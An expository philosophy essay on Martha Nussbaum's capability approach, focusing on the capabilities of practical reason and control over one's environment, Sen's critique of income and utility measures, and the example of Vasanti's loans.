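# Practical Reason and Control over One's Environment in Nussbaum's List of Central Capabilities

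## Capabilities, functionings and the ten items on Nussbaum's list

The capability approach is a family of views in political philosophy and development economics about judging how well people's lives are going. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a lecture at Stanford in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. Both start from one question, which Nussbaum words in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) as "What is each person able to do and to be?" She answers with a list of ten capabilities that a just society must secure for every citizen, up to some minimum level. Practical reason, the ability to form a view of what is good and use it to plan one's life critically, is sixth on the list, and control over one's political and material environment is tenth.

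### Why not income or satisfaction

Economists have usually measured how well off people are by what they own or how satisfied they feel. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, tested both measures on a single case, in which a fixed sum of money is divided between two people. One has a physical disability and gets half as much utility (pleasure, or the fulfilment of desires) from any given income as the other does. A utilitarian wants the largest possible total of utility, so gives each unit of money to whoever gains more from it, and the disabled person ends up with less money. If utility grows with the square root of income, for example, the total is largest when the disabled person has one fifth of the money, which leaves them with a quarter of the other person's utility instead of the half they would have at equal incomes. Sen granted that some disabled people would gain more from an extra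 unit of income than other people would, but he objected that utilitarianism does not protect those who would gain less.

Giving priority to whoever has the least total utility would instead give the disabled person more. John Rawls, the political philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was one of Sen's targets, looked at people's rights, opportunities, income, wealth and social bases of self-respect. By that measure, a disabled person with the same goods as everyone else has no special claim.

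Sen then supposed that the disabled person is cheerful, because of his temperament or his faith, or because he never expected much. His total utility is now as high as anyone's, so the rule that helped him before no longer does. Anyone who still thinks he has a claim to help must base it on something other than utility or goods. The argument won't move someone who thinks he has no such claim. Sen proposed basing the claim on the man's inability to do something basic, namely move about. Goods are only means to doing such things, and people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. Utility is a person's mental reaction to his situation, which can be cheerful even when the situation is bad.

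The usual illustration of the point about goods is a bicycle. It gives most people mobility but gives none to a person without legs, even one who finds the bicycle delightful, as in the example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Bad roads, or a custom that forbids women to cycle, can also make a bicycle useless to a healthy adult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) calls all such circumstances conversion factors, because they determine how far a person can convert a resource into something she does or is.

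National income has the same fault on a larger scale. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) compared China and India, where, according to the World Bank, income per head had grown by 5.0 percent and 1.3 percent a year respectively between 1960 and 1982. Working backward from the Bank's 1982 figures, he found that these rates implied that India's income per head was more than 50 percent higher than China's in 1960, which contradicted every other account of the period. He learned more from life expectancy (67 years in China, 55 in India) and literacy (over two thirds against about one third). Comparing the countries in this way also let him consider what had gone worse in China, which had a major famine between 1959 and 1961 and whose citizens had less access to news. Sen's objection to using income did not depend on the faulty statistics, since even correct ones would have measured commodities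 rather than the lives people led.

As for satisfaction, Sen described a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who has learned from religion, propaganda or cultural pressure to be content. Philosophers now call such cases adaptive preferences. Sen counted happiness among the things that make a life go well, but denied that it could be the only one.

### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as voting or being well nourished. It need not be strenuous, and Nussbaum's examples include lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it.

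Sen distinguished capabilities from functionings with the example of two people who are equally undernourished. One has no food because she is very poor, and the other is fasting for his religion. Their functioning is the same as far as nutrition goes, but their capabilities differ because only the person who is fasting could eat.

The word "real" in the definition excludes freedoms that exist only in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has a legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometers from the nearest polling station and has no way to get there. She has the formal freedom to vote but lacks the capability. A woman who lives next door to the polling station and could safely vote, but stays at home, has the capability without the functioning.

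Suppose a person can choose among four ways of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. If B, C and D then disappear, Sen thought one could reasonably say that her standard of living has fallen, even though she still has the life she wanted. Someone who counted only functionings would see no change. Sen suggested two ways of recording the loss. One is to attach some value to the whole set of options as well as to the one she picked. The other is to describe functionings more finely, so that choosing A when B is available is a different functioning from choosing A when it is not. On this finer description, fasting and starving are different functionings. Nussbaum uses the coarser description, on which the functioning is the same and the capability differs, and which is easier to work with.

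More options do not always mean more freedom, because the value of the options also matters. A tenth brand of washing powder adds very little to a person's freedom. If x is better than y, and y better than z, then for Sen a person who can choose between x and z is better placed than one who can choose between y and z, though each has two options. Even a person who has only x is in an important sense better placed than one who has only y.

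Nussbaum gives capabilities more weight than Sen did in 1985, when he thought it largely right to judge a person's standard of living by functionings, with capabilities as a correction. She is asking what governments should do, and she makes capabilities the goal. In her view, making people live healthily is a different policy from making it possible for them to do so, and only the second leaves them free to choose how to live. She makes an exception for children, whom the state may require to attend school because their capabilities as adults depend on it. She also admits that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used any of them.

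### Basic, internal and combined capabilities

Nussbaum uses the word "capability" at three levels. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development possible, such as a newborn's capacity for language. (Sen had used the same phrase in 1979 for the ability to do certain elementary things, like moving about or getting enough to eat.) Nussbaum rejects the idea that people with greater basic capabilities are owed more, and says that those who need more help to reach the minimum should get it.

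Internal capabilities develop from these faculties through training and experience. Nussbaum's running example is Vasanti, a poor woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who left an abusive husband. Her sewing skill, political skill and new self-confidence are internal capabilities. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the political, social and economic conditions in which the person can use it. Combined capabilities are the ones Nussbaum wants governments to secure.

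A society can develop people's internal capabilities without giving them the conditions to use them. Nussbaum notes that many states educate people well enough to argue about politics and then suppress political speech, so their citizens have the internal capability but lack the combined one. Some Indian states have the reverse problem. They let anyone take part in politics but do a terrible job of providing the schooling and health care people need to do so. These states can't be said to supply the combined capability without the internal one, because the combined capability includes the internal one by definition. Nussbaum concludes that the poor in such a state have neither, though the state has done at least something right.

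She does not always hold to this. In the same paragraph she credits Gujarat with extending political capabilities to all, citing its high participation rate, but says it has done much less for the education, information and confidence of its poor. Perhaps the best reading is that casting a vote takes little training but judging what one is voting for takes a good deal, so a person can be capable of voting without being capable of that judgment.

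Nussbaum also warns that the line between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp. People usually acquire an internal capability by exercising it in some way, and they may lose it if they have no opportunity to keep using it. Depriving people of the external conditions for using an ability can therefore, over time, damage the ability itself.

### The ten capabilities and how Nussbaum chooses them

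In shortened form, Nussbaum's list runs:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: free movement, safety from violence, sexual and reproductive choice.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using an educated mind, with freedom of expression.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without a development blighted by fear.
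6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the planning of one's life.
7. Affiliation: living with and toward others, and having the standing of a being of equal worth.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing, playing, enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking an effective part in political choices (political); holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others (material).

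Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation the special role of organizing the other eight capabilities, but no item on the list can substitute for another. If a state violates the religious freedom that its constitution guarantees, its citizens have a complaint even when they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect.

Choosing the ten items on Nussbaum's list takes judgments of value. Neither the notion of a capability nor human nature determines the choice, since people can develop all sorts of abilities and some innate capacities may be bad. Nussbaum quotes Adam Smith, who wrote that people deprived of education are "mutilated and deformed" in an essential part of their character, and then asks about other things a child might fail to develop. Nobody would say this of a child whose capacity for cruelty had withered, because that capacity is bad, even though it may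 well be innate. Nor would anyone say it of a child who never learned to whistle Yankee Doodle Dandy while standing on her head, because that ability is trivial.

Nussbaum decides which freedoms belong on the list by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. A freedom qualifies if it is so central that a person's life falls short of that standard without it. The person still has her dignity, but it is like a promissory note that nobody has honored. Nussbaum leaves less central freedoms to the ordinary political process, along with cases that are still unclear, such as plural marriage and homeschooling.

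Nussbaum acknowledges that dignity is a vague idea. She treats it as one of several connected ideas, including respect, agency and the political principles themselves, that help clarify one another, rather than as a self-evident foundation from which the ten items could be deduced. So anyone who proposes an item has to show how it connects with entitlements that people already accept. For centuries few people saw a wife's right to refuse her husband sex as a matter of bodily integrity, and Nussbaum argues for it by connecting it to a woman's health and her equality as a citizen and a worker. To support including play, she points to women who do a full day's paid work and then all the work at home, and who have little time left for friends, politics or rest. She adds that play is part of a worthwhile life as well as a means to one.

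An appeal to dignity has consequences that an appeal to satisfaction would lack. Many children with severe cognitive disabilities might be quite satisfied without schooling. The American court cases that opened public schools to them relied on dignity at crucial points, and Nussbaum agrees that a society which leaves such a child's mind undeveloped fails to treat the child as his or her dignity requires.

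Beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes Nussbaum's main method of justification as testing theories against firm intuitions, such as the conviction that rape damages human dignity, and raises the worry that some people's intuitions are undeveloped or mistaken. She replies by preferring the intuitions of people with varied experience who have tested them against rival beliefs. This helps, but it leaves open who those people are. In 2011 she wrote that the quality of the arguments should decide, not the number of supporters, which raises a similar question about who judges the quality. Sen refuses to fix a list at all partly because of such concerns.

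Nussbaum treats the list as a proposal and has revised it. In the 2000 version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, mutual recognition among people at work came under affiliation. By 2011 she had moved it to material control over one's environment.

### Two purposes

Sen has never drawn up such a list, and Nussbaum explains this largely by a difference of purpose. Sen has mainly wanted to compare people's quality of life, across countries or between groups within one country, and to persuade economists to make that comparison in terms of capabilities. Nussbaum wants to state the minimum entitlements that a constitution should secure. Her aim is narrower than his in one respect. She declines to give a full account of what makes a life good, because citizens with different religions and philosophies have to be able to accept the same political principles.

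Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, objects that this division leaves too much out. In her review of the book, *Martha Nussbaum's Creating Capabilities* (2011), she proposed defining the approach more generally, by the claims that the freedom to achieve well-being matters morally and that this freedom should be understood in terms of capabilities. In *Capabilitarianism* (2016), she listed work that serves neither purpose, including studies of technology design and the aims of education, and an article by Sen himself on economic efficiency. She is right about the field, but the two purposes still describe the main difference between Nussbaum and Sen well enough.

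Comparisons of living standards don't need a fixed list of capabilities, because they can be useful even when incomplete. Sen pointed out that if one group does better than another in some valued respect and worse in none, its standard of living is higher, and nobody has to weigh nourishment against shelter to see this. If one group is better nourished and the other better sheltered, the investigator can report both facts and leave the overall ranking open, which Sen did not consider a great failure. New problems may also call for comparisons that no one thought of before. People drafting a constitution, however, have to decide which freedoms get special protection and which to leave to ordinary politics. Nussbaum accepts that Sen can make comparisons without a systematic answer about which capabilities are central, but she doubts that it is wise to avoid giving one when he uses capabilities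 in a theory of democracy and justice.

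## Why Nussbaum says practical reason and affiliation organize the rest

Nussbaum calls two capabilities architectonic, practical reason and affiliation. In *Creating Capabilities*, she says that they "organize and pervade" the other eight, and she explains each verb separately.

Nussbaum gives an architectonic role to practical reason and affiliation, but not to control over one's environment. It is easy to mistake control for an organizing capability because it has perhaps the most general name on the list, and anyone who plans her life presumably wants some control over what happens in it. But practical reason and affiliation pervade this capability too. Its clause on work includes being able to exercise practical reason on the job and to have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers.

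### What the two verbs mean

Practical reason organizes the other capabilities because planning a life largely means choosing among the functionings they make possible and putting them in order. A woman who has good health, an education, friends and the right to seek work still has to decide how much time to spend on each, and what to give up when she can't have everything. Nussbaum considers the organizing role of practical reason more obvious than that of affiliation.

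The claim that practical reason and affiliation "pervade" the other capabilities is about each capability individually. Nussbaum gives the example of people who are well nourished but have no power to reason and plan about their own health and food. She says that their situation "is not fully commensurate with human dignity", because others are taking care of them the way we take care of infants.

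The food in this example is adequate. An infant can also be perfectly nourished by someone who decides what it eats and when, and this is fine because the infant can't yet decide such things. Adults can, or could if they had the chance, and feeding them in the same way ignores this. By using the word "fully", Nussbaum allows that feeding people who have no say has some value, and they are obviously better off than people who starve.

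Nussbaum concludes that good policy on any capability respects the individual's practical reason. She says this is just another way of referring to the place of choice in the idea of capability as freedom. If so, part of the claim follows from the definition of a capability. People who are fed like infants have the functioning of being well nourished but lack the capability, because they have no choice about it.

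Practical reason is more than choice, though. It includes forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on one's plans, and a diner can pick soup over salad without doing either. So the definition of a capability guarantees only that each one leaves people a choice. Nussbaum's claim is more ambitious if it means that people should also be able to think about, for example, what their health is for and how much of their life it should take up.

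Affiliation similarly pervades the other capabilities, so that people have them as social beings. Nussbaum says that it is not enough to offer people jobs without considering workplace relationships, or health care that neglects their need for privacy and protected zones of intimacy. A hospital that examined patients in front of strangers would fail to respect them, even if it cured them and consulted them about their treatment.

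Nussbaum wants governments to give people the opportunity for practical reason and let them decide whether to use it, but she makes an exception to this rule for respectful treatment. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can pay back to buy respectful treatment or keep and be humiliated. She finds this unacceptable, even though the citizens have a choice and the price is trivial. A government must treat people with respect, because dignity and respect generate the whole list.

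Her account of how affiliation organizes the rest is less convincing. She says that deliberation about public policy is a social matter, in which families, friendships and political groups all play a structuring role. This is true, but it concerns how a society decides what to do about the capabilities, whereas a person uses practical reason to arrange the functionings in her own life. Nussbaum could have made the parallel closer by saying that people also arrange their lives around and together with others.

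In *Functioning and Capability*, a study of Sen's and Nussbaum's ethics of development, David Crocker (1995) suggested that Nussbaum keep the idea that practical reason and affiliation "infuse" the other capabilities but drop the idea that they "organize" them. He took organizing to mean sorting the list under two headings, and he saw that this would not fit with infusion, since each item would then belong to only one of the two. Nussbaum's later explanation resolves his doubt about practical reason, because planning a life does not involve sorting a list, but the doubt still has some force for affiliation. Crocker also thought that self-respect should infuse the rest. Nussbaum has in effect accepted this, since her 2011 list places the social bases of self-respect under affiliation.

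### From Aristotle and Marx to the later list

Nussbaum first made the claim for practical reason alone. In *Nature, Function, and Capability*, Nussbaum (1988) argued that Aristotle saw the task of politics as making people able to choose and live a good life. Near the end, she asked what all the activities in such a life have in common, and found the answer in the function argument of the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

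Aristotle observes that everyone calls the highest good *eudaimonia* (flourishing), but people disagree about what it is. To make progress, he asks what human beings characteristically do, much as someone writing about playing the aulos, a Greek wind instrument, would first have to say what playing it involves. A life organized around nutrition and growth would be a plant's, one organized around perception would be an animal's, and one organized by practical reason is a human's.

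On Nussbaum's reading, Aristotle isn't excluding food and perception from the human good. He gives reason two jobs. It has an architectonic role, which is to organize the life as a whole and provide for its many activities, and it also infuses each activity and so makes it a human one. Someone who gobbles food like a wild animal isn't eating in a human way, whereas someone who thinks about how to use and enjoy it is. (In 1988, then, "architectonic" covered only the organizing. By 2011 Nussbaum was using the word for organizing and pervading together.)

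The nutrition example already appears here, as advice to lawgivers. Nussbaum wrote that they should not just hand out food and let people "graze", but should make it possible for people to regulate their nutrition by their own reason. In a footnote, she considered what this might mean for famine relief. One could argue that it favors giving people cash or paid work over giving them food directly, because cash and work let them reason about what they need.

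Nussbaum supports the special place of practical reason with Aristotle's argument against the hedonist, who wants a life of pleasure and nothing else. Aristotle describes him as choosing the life of grazing animals, and Nussbaum thinks the word "choosing" shows that he is inconsistent. By considering the alternatives and selecting one, he implicitly gives practical reason a value that his own argument denies it. This argument seems incomplete, because the hedonist can say that he uses reason only to find pleasure and would happily give it up once he had found it. Aristotle's point will persuade only people who already believe that they would lose something by giving up choice, though that may well be most people.

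Nussbaum took two further cases from Karl Marx's manuscripts of 1844. For a starving man, Marx wrote, food doesn't exist in its human form, and one could hardly say how his eating differs from an animal's. The other case is a worker who may have enough to eat but lacks choice and control over his own activity, and so feels like an animal even in his human functions. Nussbaum concluded from both cases that people need material and social conditions to live by practical reason.

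Affiliation joined practical reason as an organizing capability in 1990, in the essay *Aristotelian Social Democracy*. Crocker quotes its claim that the two "arrange all of the others", which then take on a characteristically human shape. Nussbaum's list at the time had no separate item for control over one's environment. Its tenth item was "separateness", being able to live one's own life in one's own surroundings. Nussbaum (1997), in *Capabilities and Human Rights*, gave control more emphasis after visiting development projects in India. She explained that such ideals of self-sufficiency had been less prominent on her earlier lists partly because Western feminists had often criticized them as male and Western. She therefore made the claim about practical reason and affiliation before she gave prominence to control, which one might confuse with them.

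In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum traced practical reason and affiliation to Marx. In a passage that Crocker (2008) quotes in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, she described a free and dignified being who shapes her life in cooperation with others and isn't pushed around like an animal in a herd. She wrote there that a really human life is "shaped throughout by these human powers of practical reason and sociability". She also held that each capability needs the other, since planning one's life without mutual concern and reciprocity is incompletely human.

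In the same book, Nussbaum says that for work to be truly human, a worker must be able to act as a thinking being, not just a cog in a machine, and she and the people she works with must be able to recognize one another's humanity. A job can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. On a friendly assembly line, the manager may dictate every movement of workers who like and respect one another, leaving them nothing to think about. A night watchman may plan his rounds as he pleases but speak to no one for months. Both jobs fall short on Nussbaum's view. The example of work shows why she wants two architectonic capabilities better than the example of nutrition does, since it is less obvious what affiliation adds to a well-planned diet.

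Over these years Nussbaum also changed her account of what is wrong with a life that lacks practical reason. In 1988 she called it "less than human", which is an alarming thing to say about people whom others have kept passive. Crocker, following comments by the philosopher Susan Wolf, pointed out a related problem with Nussbaum's 1990 list of human characteristics, which included perception. If every part of every item were necessary for being human, the blind musician Stevie Wonder would not be human. Crocker recommended treating humanity as a matter of degree, at least for this purpose.

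Nussbaum's later appeal to dignity handles the problem better. The well-fed people in the 2011 example have the same dignity as anyone else, and the fault is in how others treat them. In her Tanner Lectures, Nussbaum (2003) also stopped contrasting the human with the animal. She described reason as one aspect of our animal nature, but still held that practical reason and sociability together infuse truly human functioning.

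### Part, means or priority

Calling practical reason architectonic could mean that it is part of what makes every other capability valuable, that it is a means to the others, or that it outranks them. The nutrition example supports the first reading, but less directly than it may seem to.

The difficulty is that practical reason is also a separate item on the list, the sixth. If people are well fed but can't plan anything, the lack of that capability is enough to explain what is wrong with their lives, without saying that it affects the value of their nutrition. A better test would be a woman who plans her career, friendships and religious life, but whose employer provides her meals and decides everything she eats. She has a good deal of practical reason. If something is still wrong with the way she is fed, then having a say in what she eats matters to nutrition itself.

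Nussbaum's wording fits this narrower case, because the well-fed people in her example lack planning with regard to their own health and nutrition. I think most people would agree that the employer is doing something wrong, unless the woman had asked for the arrangement. How wrong it is surely depends on what is being decided. Nearly everyone would mind having no say in whom they marry, but hardly anyone minds leaving the filtering of their water to the waterworks. Nussbaum says that practical reason pervades all the other capabilities, but she doesn't say that people need an equally large say in each.

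Practical reason may also be a means to the other capabilities. People who plan their own meals know what makes them ill and what their religion forbids, so they may well eat better than people whose meals an official plans. The nutrition example can't show this, because it assumes that people with no say in their meals are well nourished.

Nussbaum also uses an idea from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit, who call a functioning "fertile" if it tends to promote other capabilities. They argue that affiliation is fertile. For Vasanti, the woman from Gujarat, Nussbaum's example is access to credit, because a loan allowed her to stay away from her violent husband, to work and to take part in politics. Credit isn't architectonic, however, since Vasanti's friendships can be complete without involving borrowing. Affiliation may be both fertile and architectonic, but for different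 reasons.

Practical reason in turn depends on the other capabilities. Nussbaum wrote in 1997 that the central capabilities "support our powers of practical reason and choice". This is surely right, since a person who is starving or in constant fear will have trouble planning much. So practical reason's special role doesn't imply that governments should attend to it before food.

Nussbaum comes closest to claiming that practical reason outranks the other capabilities in her 1988 essay. She says there that the legislator should be most centrally concerned with developing practical reason, and that a life without it as a guiding element has no chance of being good. Even the second statement only makes practical reason necessary for a good life, as food is, and being necessary doesn't rank either above the other.

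In 2011 Nussbaum allowed that some capabilities may take priority when resources are short, even though none can substitute for another. One reason she gave was that some capabilities are more fertile, meaning that they do more to promote other capabilities. The most fertile capability may be education in one country and land ownership in another. She didn't say that a capability should take priority because it is architectonic.

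So a government that can afford clinics or adult education, but not both, can't choose between them on the grounds that practical reason is architectonic. It would have to find out which would do more for people's other capabilities, and it would still owe people both. The architectonic claim does apply to how the government runs the clinics if it builds them. Patients should have a say in their treatment, and the staff should respect their privacy.

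### Trusting a doctor

Nussbaum's argument may seem to apply to too many cases. People often let others make decisions about their health. A man who has had a heart attack may eat exactly what his cardiologist tells him to, without reading anything about cholesterol. He isn't planning his own nutrition, but it would be silly to say that his doctor is treating him as an infant.

Nussbaum's 2011 wording allows for a man who lets his doctor decide what he eats. The people in her example have not been empowered to plan, whereas he could plan and has decided not to. He can ask why salt is bad for him, see another doctor, or decide to eat salty food anyway. He differs from them much as a person who fasts differs from a person who starves. The capability of practical reason therefore has to pervade the other capabilities, but people need not exercise it at every meal.

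The 1988 version is stricter, because under it eating counts as human functioning only when it is part of a life that reason organizes and infuses. The heart patient would probably still meet this standard, if trusting his doctor was a sensible decision within such a life. Someone who has always obeyed doctors out of habit might not. This is a good reason to prefer the later version, even apart from its kinder treatment of people who have had no chance to plan.

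The later version depends heavily on whether the person could really have done otherwise. A patient may be free to refuse treatment but have no other doctor within a day's travel and no idea what to ask. A nursing home may invite its residents to comment on the menu and then never change it. Although the patient and the residents formally have a say, they are closer to the infant than to the heart patient. Nussbaum gives no general measure of how much say is enough, and the question is even harder to answer for people who choose to live their whole lives under an authority, as in a convent.

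People with severe cognitive disabilities raise a different problem. Crocker, quoting the philosopher David Wasserman, notes that some cannot form their own conception of a good life, no matter how much support they get. If nutrition is fully worthy of human dignity only when people can plan it, their meals seem bound to fall short of that standard, however well others care for them.

Nussbaum wants people with cognitive disabilities to have the same capabilities as everyone else, and her solution is to have a surrogate exercise some of them on their behalf when necessary. The surrogate may even supply part of the internal capability, for example by voting on behalf of someone who is unable to make a choice. This protects people's interests and gives them a political standing that infants don't have. But when the surrogate does all the planning, it is hard to see how the disabled person's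 own practical reason pervades the other capabilities.

Affiliation probably helps more here. A carer who jokes with a disabled man over lunch and closes the door when he has a bath treats him as a social being of equal worth, whether or not he can plan his diet. Nussbaum doesn't make this argument in her discussion of the two capabilities, but it is a good reason to give affiliation, as well as practical reason, an architectonic role.

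### Is this a liberal ideal in disguise?

Many people don't think the best life is one a person plans for herself. They may value obedience to God, their parents or tradition, and consider critical reflection on these a temptation. Crocker observes that Nussbaum seems to ground justice in an ideal of human autonomy, which conflicts with moral outlooks that stress obedience to authority. Nussbaum had raised this problem herself in 1988, when she asked whether public education based on her view would "impose something on everyone from the start" and make many later choices impossible.

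The objection applies more to the claim that practical reason and affiliation are architectonic than to the list itself. A strict believer might be glad for the state to protect his freedom to plan his life, along with his health and property. But he might object to being told that his marriage, work and worship are not fully worthy of his dignity unless he can reflect on them critically.

Nussbaum replies by appealing to political liberalism, Rawls's name for the idea that citizens of different faiths and philosophies must be able to accept the same political principles. In 1997 she wrote that she meant her list to be one that people with many different conceptions of the good could agree on "as the necessary basis for pursuing their good life". They don't need to share her reasons. A member of a small and very traditional church might not admire autonomy at all, but still support the item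 on practical reason because it entails freedom of conscience and religious observance. Without that freedom, the majority could close his church.

He may also leave the capability unused and follow his priest instead. This seems to me a good reply in the case of adults.

This works less well for children. Nussbaum lets the state require them to go to school, where part of what they learn is practical reason. A person who has learned to ask whether her parents' beliefs are true can decide not to ask, but she can't easily go back to never having thought of the question. Parents who regard such doubts as a sin will not see this schooling as neutral, and I don't think Nussbaum can make it neutral within political liberalism. She could reply that leaving the child without the ability would not be neutral either, and would close off more ways of life than it kept open.

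The reply also limits how Nussbaum can use her own earlier arguments, which draw on Aristotle's function argument. That argument depends on a view of the good human life, and citizens disagree about such views. As a political liberal, she can't make it the official basis of a constitution, though an Aristotelian citizen may still find it convincing.

The remaining claim is more modest: governments shouldn't treat adult citizens as infants when they feed, cure or employ them. Someone can accept this without thinking that a self-directed life is better than an obedient one, since the claim is only about how officials may treat people. Much of what Nussbaum says in 2011 can be read this way, including her statement that good policy respects a person's practical reason.

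Even the modest claim assumes that all citizens are entitled to the same respect. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, argues that Nussbaum's liberal principles rest mainly on this assumption. He grants that practical reason is plausibly a universal human characteristic, since people everywhere can reflect on whom to marry or how to make a living. But it doesn't follow that every society must give everyone an equal right to act on such reflection. In his view, people with different beliefs will agree on liberal principles only if they already understand human dignity as including a strong form of equality.

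Katzer seems to be right about this, and Nussbaum acknowledges it. In *Creating Capabilities*, she says that equality has a "primitive place" in the theory, meaning that she assumes it at that point, though she expects its fit with the rest of the theory to confirm it. Her argument therefore gives someone who believes that some castes are born to serve others little reason to change his mind. But he disagrees with her about equality. A traditional believer who thinks that everyone is equal before God can accept her political principles without accepting that he ought to run his own life.

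## Political and material control over one's environment

The tenth capability on Nussbaum's list has a political part and a material part. "Environment" here means the laws, property and workplaces around a person, since the natural world comes under the eighth capability. *The Central Capabilities*, a chapter of *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011), includes seven entitlements under the tenth capability, each of which protects people from a different way of being at the mercy of others.

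### Votes, speech and association

The political part begins with being able to "participate effectively in political choices that govern one's life". The word "effectively" excludes rights that exist only on paper. In many countries women can legally vote but face violence if they leave the house. Nussbaum argues in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that these women lack the right to vote in the sense that matters for justice. She thinks her approach favors measures like the amendments to India's constitution that reserve a third of the seats on village councils for women.

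Participating effectively probably means that a citizen's participation counts for about as much as anyone else's. It can't mean getting one's way, because hardly any single vote changes the result of a large election and many voters end up on the losing side. The equal-influence reading would explain why Nussbaum worries about money as well as violence. She argues that the freedom of rich people to make large campaign donations reduces the worth of everyone else's right to vote, and in many circumstances she would welcome limits on such donations.

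Together, poor people can still have a good deal of influence. In the Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, she credits India's village councils with giving the rural poor a powerful voice, and considers it clear that they decided the 2004 election. Nobody has to use this capability, however. The American Amish, for example, believe it is wrong to take part in politics but support citizens' right to vote.

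The next two entitlements, free speech and free association, guard against a government that holds elections but silences its critics or breaks up their meetings. Freedom of expression also appears under senses, imagination and thought, and the freedoms of assembly and political speech also appear under affiliation, so a government that bans a protest march may violate three capabilities at once. The overlap is untidy, but each item protects these freedoms for a different reason. Under the tenth item, speech matters because people who can't express themselves have no way to challenge the society they live in. Nussbaum also quotes Sen's argument that political rights are "crucial also for the formulation of needs". For example, the people of a village may not realize that their well is making them ill until they discuss their symptoms with one another.

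Private people, as well as governments, can take away political capabilities. A husband who locks his wife in on election day, for example, takes away her capability to vote, just as a law against her voting would. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution limits what Congress may do, which leaves it unclear whether a private person can violate the right to free speech. The Indian Constitution says that all citizens shall have the right, and Nussbaum prefers this wording because it can also cover obstruction by private people.

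### Property, jobs and the home

The material part begins with the ability to own land and other goods, with property rights equal to everyone else's. The requirement of equality, which was missing in 1997, rules out, for example, inheritance laws that favor sons. Nussbaum complained that year that most of the religious legal systems in Indian civil law treated the sexes unequally, although the constitution guaranteed equality. Property also protects women from domestic violence as well as poverty. Nussbaum cites Bina Agarwal's finding that women with land rights can stand up to such violence much better than landless women can.

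Having equal property rights is different from having equal property. A farm laborer may have the same legal right to buy land as anyone else, but no prospect of affording any. The item also includes "being able to hold property", and a capability is a real opportunity, so he seems to have a complaint, though the wording doesn't specify how much property he should be able to get.

The clause also does not protect whatever people already own. In some early decisions, India's Supreme Court gave constitutional protection to the estates of feudal landlords, called zamindars. Nussbaum thinks this was a mistake, because land reform can be essential to justice. On her view, a state may break up large estates partly for the sake of the capability to hold property.

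Nussbaum's 1997 list included "the right to employment", which sounds like the promise of a job. She later changed this to the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. The change may only be a clarification, because elsewhere in the 1997 article she writes of a freedom to seek employment outside the home. She says there that women don't have this right if employers systematically reject them because of their sex, or if someone will beat them for going out. The later wording covers both cases, but it doesn't help someone who is free to apply for any job on equal terms and lives in a town where there are none.

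Freedom from unwarranted search and seizure protects people from officials who enter their homes or take their belongings without good legal grounds. It makes sense to count this as material control, since people have little control over belongings that police can take at will. The freedom also has a political use, because a government that can search critics' homes whenever it likes can suppress criticism with little need to ban newspapers.

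The last entitlement is to work "as a human being", which means exercising practical reason on the job and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. It protects people from employers who hire them on equal terms and then treat them as cogs. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum had already moved mutual recognition at work from affiliation to control over one's environment. It fits slightly oddly there, because workers can recognize one another's humanity without controlling anything, but the move does put the entitlements about work in one place.

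### Did control grow out of "separateness"?

Control over one's environment took the place of separateness, or living one's own life in one's own surroundings, which was on Nussbaum's 1990 list. She doesn't say that she renamed the capability, though it would be natural to assume so.

The evidence suggests that only part of the new item came from the old one. Nussbaum says in her 1997 article that control had a "more muted role" in earlier versions of the list, which implies that it had some role. She also quotes her 1995 list, which guaranteed non-interference with choices that are "especially personal and definitive of selfhood". A person whose home and belongings are safe from intruders lives in her own surroundings in a fairly literal sense, so the entitlements to property and to freedom from search seem to have developed from separateness.

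Voting doesn't fit the idea of separateness, which concerns what a person may keep to herself, because a voter tries to influence what everyone will have to live with. The political part seems to have a different origin. Nussbaum wrote in 1997 that her earlier lists had appeared to give less room to the traditional political liberties than Rawls did, and that the new version corrected this "defect of emphasis".

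### Vasanti's two loans

Nussbaum's main example of material control is Vasanti, the woman from Gujarat whose sewing and political skills illustrated internal capabilities earlier. As Nussbaum summarizes the story in a lecture, Vasanti's husband gambled and drank away the household money. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy because the local government paid men to have one, so Vasanti had no children to help her. He became more abusive, and eventually she went back to her own family.

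Vasanti's father, who used to make parts for Singer sewing machines, had died, and her brothers were running an auto parts business in his old shop. She lived there and used one of his machines to make eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers then lent her the money for a second machine, which rolls the edges of saris. She took the loan, but she didn't like depending on them. They had wives and children, and their support could have stopped at any time.

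The Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), founded by Ela Bhatt, then helped her get a bank loan of her own. She used it to pay back her brothers, and by the time of Nussbaum's lecture she had repaid almost all of the bank loan. She could also take SEWA's classes to learn to read and write.

Vasanti's second loan was the same size as the debt it replaced, but it gave her what Wolff and De-Shalit, the philosophers behind the idea of fertile functionings, call capability security. In their book *Disadvantage*, they argue that governments should give people capabilities that they can count on in the future. While Vasanti owed money to her brothers, she could work and look after her health, but they could call in the loan or turn her out of the house whenever they wanted. With the second loan, as Nussbaum explains, she could make the payments as long as she worked regularly, and could even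 save a little.

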